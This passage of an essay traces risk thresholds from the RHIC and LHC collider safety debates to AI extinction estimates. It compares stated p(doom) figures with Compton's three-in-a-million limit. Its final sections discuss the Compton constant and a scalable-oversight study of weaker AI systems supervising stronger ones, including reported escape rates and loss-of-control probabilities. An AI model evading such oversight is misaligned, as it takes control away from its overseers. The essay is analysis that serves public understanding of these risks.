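In a note he added in 2015, he guessed how. On the panel's most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would already have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would then have been e^(−10,000), which is practically zero, so its survival rules out a near-certain catastrophe. But if the risk at RHIC were one in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made one dangerous strangelet on the Moon on average, with a 37% chance of having made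 none. The Moon's survival is therefore only weak evidence against a risk of that size. To be 95% confident, the panel would have had to set each lunar bound about three times higher.

After Kent's criticisms, the authors removed the reassuring phrases. Kent wrote in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) that they had shifted "their ground considerably". As he understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original report, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again or to tell the press about the change. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version.

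### Kent's limit of one in 10¹⁵

With the reassuring phrases gone, the panel no longer claimed to know what bound would be good enough. Kent tried to find one by looking at the risks governments accept elsewhere, and chose British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required the risk of serious harm from a waste site to stay below one in 100,000 a year for the people most exposed, and wanted operators to keep reducing the risk until it fell below one in a million. The accidents this policy covered would typically kill fewer than ten people.

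Kent took five as a representative number of deaths, and so read British policy as accepting no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing five people. Killing six billion is at least 1.2 billion times as bad, so the acceptable probability should be at least 1.2 billion times smaller, or about one in 10¹⁵ a year. He thought risk aversion should push the limit lower. Counting future generations would also lower it. If ten billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, each for a century, extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives, and the limit would fall to about one in 10²² a year.

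Even the strongest bound in the table, 2 in 10¹² a year, is 2,000 times higher than the first of these limits.

Kent's extension of the nuclear waste policy to human extinction can be challenged, however. The waste policy limits the risk to the people most exposed. If each person's own risk were all that counted, a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing everybody would satisfy the policy, since nobody would face a higher risk than that. Kent's limit is a billion times stricter because he also assumes that a disaster gets worse at least in proportion to the number of people it kills. That assumption is Kent's and isn't part of the waste policy as he describes it, though few would deny that killing more people is worse.

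Álvaro De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent asked in return whether any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, say through radiation. If not, he argued, it should not approve a risk of extinction that is at least as bad. He allowed that the benefits of research, including the small chance of a discovery that saves many lives, might justify some risk. But the laboratories had claimed that the risk was negligible, not that it was worth taking.

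Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the chance that a large asteroid will wipe out humanity, roughly one in a billion a year. Dar and colleagues' bound of 2 in a billion narrowly fails this test. Kent objected that an industry killing 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

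The physicists' better reply was that theory alone ruled out the disaster, so the weakness of the cosmic-ray bounds did not matter. Jaffe and colleagues stressed that the assumptions needed to invalidate those bounds would not make dangerous strangelets more likely. This is a good point. The bounds are weak because of limits on what astronomers can observe, which should not worry someone who trusts the theory. The estimate of 2 in 10³⁵ satisfies even Kent's strictest limit. Kent accepted that the position might be defensible and did not try to refute it, but said that the laboratory had originally made a different case to the public. The theoretical argument also depends on physicists being right about a form of matter that nobody has seen.

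### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

Advances in theory can weaken a theoretical safety assurance, as happened with black holes. In 1999 the physicists had said that RHIC could not make them because gravity was far too weak. Johnson records in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's reply. If space has extra dimensions that are too small to notice, gravity could be much stronger at very short distances, and CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) might produce microscopic black holes, a prospect some theorists welcomed.

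Physicists then relied on Stephen Hawking's prediction that black holes emit radiation and evaporate. One small enough for the LHC to make should disappear in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. But no experiment had been sensitive enough to observe the radiation directly, and a few theorists had questioned whether all black holes emit it.

In 2008 CERN's management commissioned a new safety assessment, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008). They calculated that cosmic rays had subjected the Earth to the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, and the Sun to about a billion. They were less worried about strangelets than before, because data from RHIC had matched simple thermal models that predict fewer strangelets at higher energies. For black holes they relied on a companion study, *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*,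 by Giddings and Mangano (2008).

Giddings and Mangano thought the case that black holes evaporate was very strong, but they considered what would happen if black holes did not. Most black holes made at the LHC would start with an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. Cosmic rays would have made the same kind of black holes, and charged particles lose energy steadily as they pass through matter. The lighter ones would have stopped inside the Earth and the heavier ones inside the Sun. Both have survived, so charged black holes must be harmless.

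The danger from a neutral black hole would be harder to rule out. One made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth or even the Sun, so their survival does not show that neutral black holes are harmless. The LHC might make a slower one that stayed inside the Earth. A neutral black hole that never evaporated would be a very odd object, because the known way for a black hole to lose its charge involves much the same physics as evaporation. Giddings and Mangano assumed that one could exist anyway and calculated how fast it would grow.

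How fast a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow depends on the distance below which the extra dimensions make gravity stronger. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the Earth was destroyed. If it is more, the Earth might be destroyed sooner, but black holes made by cosmic rays should then have already destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars. These remains of dead stars are dense enough to stop even a neutral black hole. Astronomers know of some that are at least a billion years old, which rules out stable black holes if the distance is more than about 1.5 nanometres. Together the two arguments cover every possible distance, and both apply between 1.5 and 20 nanometres.

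Wherever Giddings and Mangano (2008) were unsure, they assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside stars. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The result applies to a particular range of energies, so physicists have to redo the work for more powerful machines. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) did this for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

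### The chance that the argument is wrong

Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute saw a difficulty that more physics could reduce but not remove. When a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this is only the probability of disaster if the report's reasoning is sound. Readers also need to allow for the chance that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

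P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, and one in a thousand reports of this quality contains a serious flaw. Suppose also that if this report is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. The case in which the report is sound contributes about one in a billion to the total risk. The case in which it is flawed contributes a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

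A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The analysis by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, and if each had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the analysis would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error. Kent's own paper contained an error for twelve years, giving the panel's weakest bound as twice its true value until Johnson queried the figure.

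Serious physicists have also made much larger mistakes. In 1954 weapon designers at Los Alamos predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The collider reports also had a flaw of this kind. In 2005 Max Tegmark, who would propose the Compton constant twenty years later, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a problem with using the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Even if planets were often destroyed, anyone able to ask the question would be living on one that had survived. After correcting for this, they still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. By then RHIC had been running for five years on the strength of a report that had overlooked the problem.

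Ord and colleagues then applied their formula to the LHC. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without an argument for it, and said the safety report should not settle the question of the LHC's safety.

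"Probing the Improbable" is weakest on the probability of disaster if a safety argument fails. The paper acknowledges that nobody has much idea what this probability is, and its estimate of the overall risk depends almost entirely on it. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that the danger is real. If Giddings and Mangano had made a mistake about white dwarfs, black holes would still have to form, fail to evaporate, lose their charge and grow quickly to cause a disaster. Someone who considers all these conditions could reasonably give a figure far below 0.15%. The physicists hadn't done that calculation, though, and it is hard to see how they could do it with much confidence.

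Critics also complained that the method would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answered that without a plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also accepted that their own paper might be wrong. But even if there were a 90% chance that it was, a reader should still raise a report's risk estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

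A second safety argument helps if it doesn't depend on the first. "Probing the Improbable" praised Giddings and Mangano for providing one, because their argument from the survival of dense stars still holds if black holes don't evaporate. Kent had warned, however, that the theoretical and empirical arguments against a strangelet disaster were not independent, since deriving a bound from the survival of the Moon or the stars requires some of the same theory.

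Opponents of the LHC also took their case to court, which raised the question of how a judge should treat the physicists' numbers. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Johnson reports that Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at an Oxford institute, mentioned probabilities of disaster below one in 10⁴⁰. Johnson objects that the chance of such a figure being wrong is far greater than the figure itself. If there were even a one-in-a-million chance that the safety argument was flawed, the total risk could be that low only if the chance of disaster given a flawed argument were below one in 10³⁴. A judge may still believe Mangano, but should treat his number as a sign of his confidence and not as a measurement of the risk.

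### Who decided what was safe enough

Nobody had given the laboratories a limit on risk to meet. The Brookhaven panel said in its revised report that it would not try to decide what probability was acceptable or weigh the probability against the harm. Dar and colleagues used the legal standard "beyond reasonable doubt". Compton, by contrast, had named a figure of three in a million, and the panel's weakest usable bound was about three times higher than that.

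Four of the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 review worked in the laboratory's own theory division. One of them, Mangano, had also co-written the black-hole study on which the review relied. They were as well qualified as anyone to judge the physics, but how much risk to impose on six billion people is not a question of physics, and their employer had an obvious interest in the answer.

The physicists could avoid the question of how much risk was acceptable as long as they maintained that there was none. Once the possibility of an error in their reasoning is allowed for, the risk is no longer zero, and someone has to decide how much is too much. Kent wanted this settled well before any such experiment, in a debate that included experts with no stake in the experiment. Ord and colleagues asked for a multidisciplinary group to work out, among other things, how many expected deaths were acceptable.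 They predicted that CERN would probably go ahead without further analysis, and when the LHC started up there was still no agreed limit.

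## AI enters the comparison and developers state their odds, from 2008

Some of the people who argued about the LHC in 2008 were already worried about AI. As CERN prepared to switch the collider on, they debated on blogs how sure anyone could be that it was safe. One early writer on AI risk thought that even one in a million was too high an estimate of the danger, but admitted that he couldn't make a million equally confident statements and be wrong only once. He left this inconsistency unresolved. He was still sure that the money and political effort needed to stop the collider would be better spent on the dangers of superintelligence or nanotechnology, which he considered greater.

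The philosopher Derek Leben also begins with the LHC in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, a 2020 essay in *Philosophy Now*. He asks how probable the destruction of humanity has to be before it outweighs the benefits of an activity. He takes his method from Pascal, who held that any chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite gain, but adds that the chance must first be plausible. He thinks a collider black hole may fail that test, while an AI catastrophe passes it. By this reasoning alone, people should not build AI. But Leben then adds a second catastrophe, in which humanity dies out because it never built a superintelligent AI to protect it from some other threat. If that is plausible too, both building AI and not building it risk an infinite loss. Leben says the two cancel out and leave only the ordinary benefits of AI, such as an end to poverty and disease, so he reaches the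 permission conclusion that people should build it.

Leben's argument is weakest where it cancels one infinite loss against the other. Infinity minus infinity is undefined, and his method ignores how likely each catastrophe is once it counts as plausible. Someone who thought AI had a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that humanity had a 1% chance of dying out without it, would get the same advice as someone who reversed those odds. If extinction is an enormous but finite loss, the probabilities matter.

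By 2023 the Trinity story had become a way to introduce AI risk to general readers. The Economist opened an article on the chances of an AI apocalypse with Fermi's bet and Bethe's calculation. This use of the story is closest to the method conclusion. For AI, the magazine reported forecasts. According to its subtitle, professional "superforecasters" were more optimistic than AI experts.

Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer*, released the same year, brought the story to a much larger audience. Oppenheimer tells General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, that the chance of destroying the world is "near zero", and Groves replies that zero would be nice. Although the film is not about AI, the exchange can serve as a warning about it because the men go ahead without the certainty that Groves asks for. The exchange also presents the physicists' argument as a probability, which Bethe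 said the argument could not support.

### What executives have said

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined hundreds of AI experts and public figures in signing a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no probability, so any comparison between an AI company's odds and Compton's figure has to rely on interviews, where executives have given imprecise answers or none.

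Amodei gave his best-known figure at a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said he hated the term p(doom), then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and the chance that they go "really, really well" at 75%. The interviewer had asked about the destruction of humanity, but Amodei did not say what he counted as bad. His two numbers also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a middling future, so he was probably giving a rough impression. Some reports have since made his answer more definite. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, takes the future that might go badly to mean "our existence". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) is closer to his meaning, giving a range of 10% to 25% for "a catastrophic outcome".

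In October 2024, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Elon Musk gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) noted in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* that he was raising billions for his own AI company, xAI, at the time. Musk was more specific in March 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz asked him how likely it was that killer robots would annihilate humanity. He answered "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent", in five to ten years, according to The Spectator's *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us*. Unlike Amodei's figure, this was an estimate of the chance of extinction within a stated period.

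By July 2026 Musk no longer wanted to repeat the number. When the interviewer in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) put it to him twice, he first said only that the risk was "not zero", then talked about the eventual heat death of the universe. She then asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10% to 20% chance of blowing up. "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it," he replied, then said that everything he had done about AI, including helping to found OpenAI, seemed to have sped it up.

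He also said that even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it, because the most likely outcome is abundance for all. But survival would still be the most likely outcome at a 20% or even a 40% risk of extinction. Compton's rule was far stricter. On Buck's account, Compton would have called off the tests if someone had proved even a 0.001% chance that they would destroy the planet.

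Several other executives have given no number. Altman told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", and the writer Amanda Shendruk listed him only as "above 0%" in a table of p(doom) figures in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026). Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, called himself an optimist in 2025 but described the underlying risk as "pretty high". Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Royle in August 2026 that the risk was not zero and that anything more precise would be guessing.

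Ibrahim's answer is honest, but "not zero" could mean one in a billion or one in two, so it doesn't show whether a company is above or below Compton's limit. The comparison with that limit therefore counts most against companies whose leaders give a number. Amodei's 25% appears in almost every article on the subject, and an executive who saw this would have good reason to say as little as possible.

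Executives may not believe what they say in public, either. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, says they choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private conversations he has heard, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave a harsher opinion of their motives in a November 2026 interview. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) reports him saying that Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta understand the risks, don't care about them and want the money.

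### Coxon's resignation and the researchers' figures

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and in a series of posts on X he accused it and OpenAI of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while those at Anthropic understood them well but were locked in a race to reach superintelligence first.

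At least ten people had already left AI companies over such fears by June 2025, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). But Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and Axios judged that it became far more explosive when Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with it. Hubinger led the company's research on making models do what their developers intend. He gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence do what its developers intend.

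Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Hubinger did give one, for a period that runs to 2036. Some journalists combined Hubinger's odds with Coxon's date. Shendruk describes Hubinger's figure as the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030, and a summary in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the period as "this decade". Both versions shorten Hubinger's forecast period by about six years, which makes the forecast considerably more alarming.

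Nautilus quotes two other researchers. Geoffrey Irving puts the chance of a deadly AI disaster at about 50%. He traces the danger mostly to actions within the next decade, though the disaster itself could come later. Drake Thomas, who works on risk at Anthropic, gave no estimate but wrote that he would gladly burn all his shares in the company for a 1% better chance of survival.

Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, said he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, meaning better ways of giving it the goals they intend. Then "most people could die". A p(doom) would also have to account for how likely companies are to build it that way, and he gave neither that probability nor a p(doom).

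Asked about Hubinger's figure on the BBC programme *Newsnight* on 9 September, Hinton said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* adds that he thought it "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%. In December 2024 he had told BBC Radio 4 that the chance of extinction within 30 years was 10% to 20%. If the risk is the same every year, that earlier estimate implies between 0.35% and 0.74% a year, lower than the roughly 1.05% a year implied by 10% in a decade.

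Public estimates of the risk range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reports both extremes. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who then worked at Meta, put the risk below 0.01%, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, put it at 99.999999%. Axios gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99%, which would leave humanity one chance in 10,000 instead of one in 100 million.

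Some people suspected that Hubinger's post was marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. The Los Angeles Times also reports the view that the big companies talk about danger to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. Both motives could lead a company to exaggerate, but neither explains Coxon very well, because he had just left and was publicly calling his former employer irresponsible. They don't explain Hinton either, who left Google in 2023. And if Coxon is right that executives tone down their fears for the press, commercial pressure has been lowering the odds that developers state publicly as well as raising them.

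The table lists odds that can be traced to a speaker and, in most cases, an occasion. The first three rows give odds from executives, and the rest give odds from researchers.

| Speaker | Role when speaking | Date and occasion | Event | Time horizon | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | September 2025, Axios conference | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% | Axios |
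| Elon Musk | Head of xAI | October 2024, conference in Riyadh | AI "goes bad" | None given | 10% to 20% | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Elon Musk | Head of xAI | March 2025, interview with Ted Cruz | Killer robots annihilate humanity | 5 to 10 years | 10% to 20% | The Spectator |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Independent, formerly at Google | December 2024, BBC Radio 4 | Human extinction | 30 years | 10% to 20% | NDTV |
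| Geoffrey Hinton | Independent, formerly at Google | September 2026, BBC *Newsnight* | AI kills all humans | 10 years | 10% is "not unreasonable" | NDTV Profit |
| Evan Hubinger | Head of alignment science at Anthropic | September 2026, post on X | Human extinction | 10 years | Over 10% | Nautilus |
| Geoffrey Irving | Former chief scientist, UK AI Security Institute | September 2026, post on X | Everyone dies as a result of superintelligence | Caused mostly by actions within 10 years | About 50% | Nautilus |
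| Yann LeCun | Researcher at Meta | Before he left Meta; occasion not given | AI takes over or destroys humanity | None given | Below 0.01% | TechRadar |
| Roman Yampolskiy | AI safety researcher | Occasion not given | AI wipes out humanity | None given | 99.999999% | TechRadar |

Nautilus described Coxon, Hubinger and Irving as among the first to put such a short time frame on their forecasts. But Musk had done so in March 2025, when he gave Cruz odds at least as high as Hubinger's over the same or a shorter period. The September 2026 forecasts were newsworthy because of who made them. Musk is famous for his predictions and had made this one while promoting his own company, whereas Hubinger's job was to prevent the outcome he was describing.

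### How far the odds are from Compton's figure

Hubinger's 10% is about 33,000 times Compton's limit of three in a million. With eight billion people alive, it comes to 800 million expected deaths, against 24,000 at Compton's limit. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, while Compton was talking about bomb tests, but the longer period explains little of the difference. If each test had carried a risk of three in a million, the Manhattan Project would have needed about 35,000 tests, or nearly ten a day for ten years, to reach a 10% chance of catastrophe.

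Multiplying by the world's population does not work for Amodei's 25%, because he did not say that everyone would die if things went badly. His figure is about 83,000 times Compton's, but the two are probabilities of different events.

A tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022 produced a more representative set of numbers. It brought together AI experts and superforecasters, people with training in forecasting methods and usually a good record on political and economic questions. They spent months trying to persuade one another. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. These results are nearly four years old, and AI systems have become far more capable since then.

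| Figure | Multiple of Compton's limit | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Irving, about 50% | 167,000 | 4 billion |
| Hubinger, over 10% | More than 33,000 | More than 800 million |
| Median AI expert in 2022, 3% | 10,000 | 240 million |
| Median superforecaster in 2022, 0.38% | 1,300 | 30 million |
| LeCun, below 0.01% | Less than 33 | Less than 800,000 |
| Compton's limit, three in a million | 1 | 24,000 |

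Even the superforecasters, whom The Economist described as the optimists, gave a figure more than a thousand times higher than the limit, so the contrast doesn't depend on the most pessimistic people in the field. LeCun is the only person in the table who might think the risk acceptable by Compton's standard. His figure is an upper bound, and his actual estimate would have to be at least 33 times lower to meet that standard.

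### Whether such probabilities are worth anything

All of this assumes that the percentages mean something, which many people deny. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". The fullest version of the objection is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay from AI as Normal Technology by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They reissued it in October 2026, after the uproar over Coxon, with a new preface in which they say that the latest estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones and are "not the result of a validated model or method". They object specifically to forecasts of extinction. Narayanan himself advises a panel that forecasts the progress of AI, and they don't accuse anyone of trying to mislead.

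Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count similar events in the past, as a car insurer does. The insurer's estimate varies by perhaps 20% depending on which drivers count as similar. Extinction by AI has no close precedent. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these bears on whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that deaths from AI so far are too few to show a trend, and that a trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones that people fear.

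Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a theory. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an asteroid strike. Astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate the frequency of an impact large enough to end civilisation, even though nobody has seen one. No such theory exists for AI, where the outcome depends on technical progress and on what governments do. The Compton constant is one attempt to calculate the probability for AI.

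Konopinski and his colleagues had a theory of how hot air gains and loses energy. The collider physicists also had a theory to work from, and they could count cosmic-ray collisions. A p(doom) rests only on the forecaster's own judgement, like Compton's figure of "slightly less" than three in a million, which Bethe thought Compton had made up.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show that a forecaster is good at estimating the odds of very rare events. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk from AI at 1% and another at one in a million, which is close to the gap between an AI researcher's odds and Compton's limit. The first may have the better record on elections and wars and still be wildly wrong about tiny risks, because such errors barely affect a forecaster's score under ordinary scoring rules.

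They support this with a thought experiment. One forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. The first is clearly better. But if the two judge different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around 100 million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic rule. This rule penalises a forecaster more steeply the less probability she gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared error, it would take about a trillion forecasts.

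The numbers are that large partly because the two forecasters judge different events, so luck in which questions each one gets hides the small difference in skill. If they judged the same events, roughly 100,000 forecasts would probably be enough. Nobody has a record that long either, so the conclusion still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In some circles, they say, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment to the cause. The logarithmic scoring rule can also push estimates up, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. An unsure forecaster therefore has reason to choose the high end of her range. But nobody scores Hubinger's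 or Amodei's estimates, so this bias can't explain them.

Hinton agrees with a good deal of this. He told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", though he has given them himself. When he calls it very foolish to assume 1%, he may mean that a low figure claims more than a middling one. He can't mean that he knows the risk is above 1% if he doesn't know how to estimate it. Someone who says 1% is 99% sure that things will be fine, and Hinton thinks nobody can be that sure about something that has never happened. The same reasoning would count against Yampolskiy, who is almost certain that things won't be fine.

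A critic can accept that the numbers are guesses and still argue that people need them. Suppose that delaying superintelligence by a year would lead to ten million deaths because medicines would arrive later, and that a catastrophe would kill eight billion people. Judged only by expected deaths, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 1 in 800, or about 0.13 percentage points. Anyone who rejects the delay to get those medicines sooner is acting as though it would lower the risk by less than that, even if they never state a figure. Stating one at least lets other people dispute it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to the essay by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, makes the related argument that stating beliefs as probabilities lets people keep track of who has been right about AI.

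A reader commenting on AI as Normal Technology pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary or would make things worse. The reader agreed that governments should look for policies that make sense across a range of estimates. That approach works well where such policies exist. Rules that make companies report accidents, for example, would be useful whether the risk of extinction was 10% or zero. The approach helps less in deciding whether to build a superintelligence at all, since that would be reasonable at the low end of the range and monstrous at the high end.

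Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is to governments' use of forecasts. They argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it owes the public an explanation that no forecaster can give. They accept forecasting as an academic exercise and say that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. Most people who cite Compton's figure are discussing what AI companies do, and the essay does not object to that use of the numbers.

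A developer's own belief matters there even if it is badly founded. Suppose a man thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the mushrooms he has picked are poisonous, and he serves them to his guests without telling them. Even if he knows nothing about mushrooms and these turn out to be safe, he has treated his guests badly. He couldn't excuse himself by saying that his 10% came from no validated method. If he can't tell how dangerous the mushrooms are, that is a reason to find out before serving them.

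This argument applies only to people who both hold the belief and make the decision. Hubinger has stated the belief but does not run Anthropic. Amodei does run it, but his 25% may include disasters that most people would survive. Musk comes closest, since he controls an AI company and has given odds for extinction itself, though he now says only that they are above zero. The argument doesn't apply to executives who have never given a number, unless someone can show what they believe in private.

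## Compton's figure as a standard for AI companies, from 2025

Two proposals in the spring of 2025 tried to turn Compton's figure from an anecdote into a standard for AI. In March, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang asked that the tolerated risk of losing control of AI stay near three in a million and out of double-digit percentages. In April, Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark proposed that researchers calculate the Compton constant, the probability of losing control. The two proposals depend on each other, because a company needs both a limit and an estimate of its risk to judge whether that risk is acceptable.

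### How rivalry could raise the limit

Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote mainly for governments. They expect superintelligence to give the state that controls it dangerous power over other states. They also think a state that lost control of its AI while rushing for the lead would endanger everyone. A government that rushes to prevent a rival's victory therefore makes a loss of control more likely.

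Suppose two governments are deciding whether to build a superintelligence, and each project has a 10% chance of escaping control and ruining both countries. If only one government goes ahead, the risk is still 10%, and if both do, the chance that at least one project escapes is 19%. Holding back therefore removes nine percentage points of risk, but it lets the rival win in the 90% of cases where nothing goes wrong.

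If the two countries are equally likely to win a race that ends safely, an official who expects the rival to go ahead should go ahead too whenever she thinks the rival's victory would be more than about 18% as bad as losing control. Her counterpart can reason the same way. Both countries then run a 19% risk of losing control, although both might have preferred that nobody build the system.

Compton, by contrast, reportedly preferred Nazi rule to any chance of ending humanity. An official who agreed with him would accept only a risk far below 18% to prevent a rival's victory, and would hold back even if rivals did not. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect officials to be so strict, so they want states to deter one another.

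AI companies are under similar pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. How much risk Anthropic will accept now depends partly on how close its rivals are, which is what Hendrycks and his co-authors feared would happen with states.

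Wang now leads AI work at Meta, one of the companies in the race. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports a post from autumn 2026 in which he warned that humanity may lose control of self-improving AI. He thought a good future was possible, but probably only if the whole industry left its "default path". This fits his earlier view that competitors can't safely slow down one at a time, but it sets no limit that Meta could be checked against.

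### The Compton constant and Tegmark's 90%

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Tegmark and his students propose estimating the constant by modelling how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones, which would then supervise still stronger ones, and so on.

In a May 2025 Guardian article archived by News Sniffer, Tegmark said he had done calculations akin to Compton's and found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The paper's main text gives no value for the constant, although the article describes the paper immediately after the 90% figure, and a reader would naturally assume that the figure comes from it. Tegmark and his students write that their framework could provide an estimate once someone has tried it in more realistic settings, which they list as future work.

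They report that Alan Turing and Geoffrey Hinton thought loss of control was the default outcome of building superintelligence, that Yann LeCun thought the probability was negligible, and that Dario Amodei put it at 10% to 20% in 2023. If they had calculated a figure of 90% themselves, this would have been the obvious place to give it.

The nearest thing in the paper is a set of results from four simplified test settings. When the stronger system was well ahead of its overseer, the estimated chance that oversight would succeed ranged from 51.4% in the best setting to 9.8% in the worst, so the chance of failure ranged from about 49% to 90%. Tegmark may have had the worst setting in mind, but nothing in the article or the paper confirms it. He and his students were especially careful about that setting, writing that it was "premature to draw a conclusion" from its high escape rates.

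*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Publication there lends some support to the paper's framework, but not to the number Tegmark gave a newspaper.

Others soon repeated the 90% figure as a finding. PC Gamer reported a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI "could pose its own threat to humanity", which is hard to interpret because almost any powerful technology could pose a threat. In September 2026 Tegmark gave a less precise and more conditional estimate. According to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, he put the chance of losing control in the next few decades at "way above 50%", given a completely unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots.

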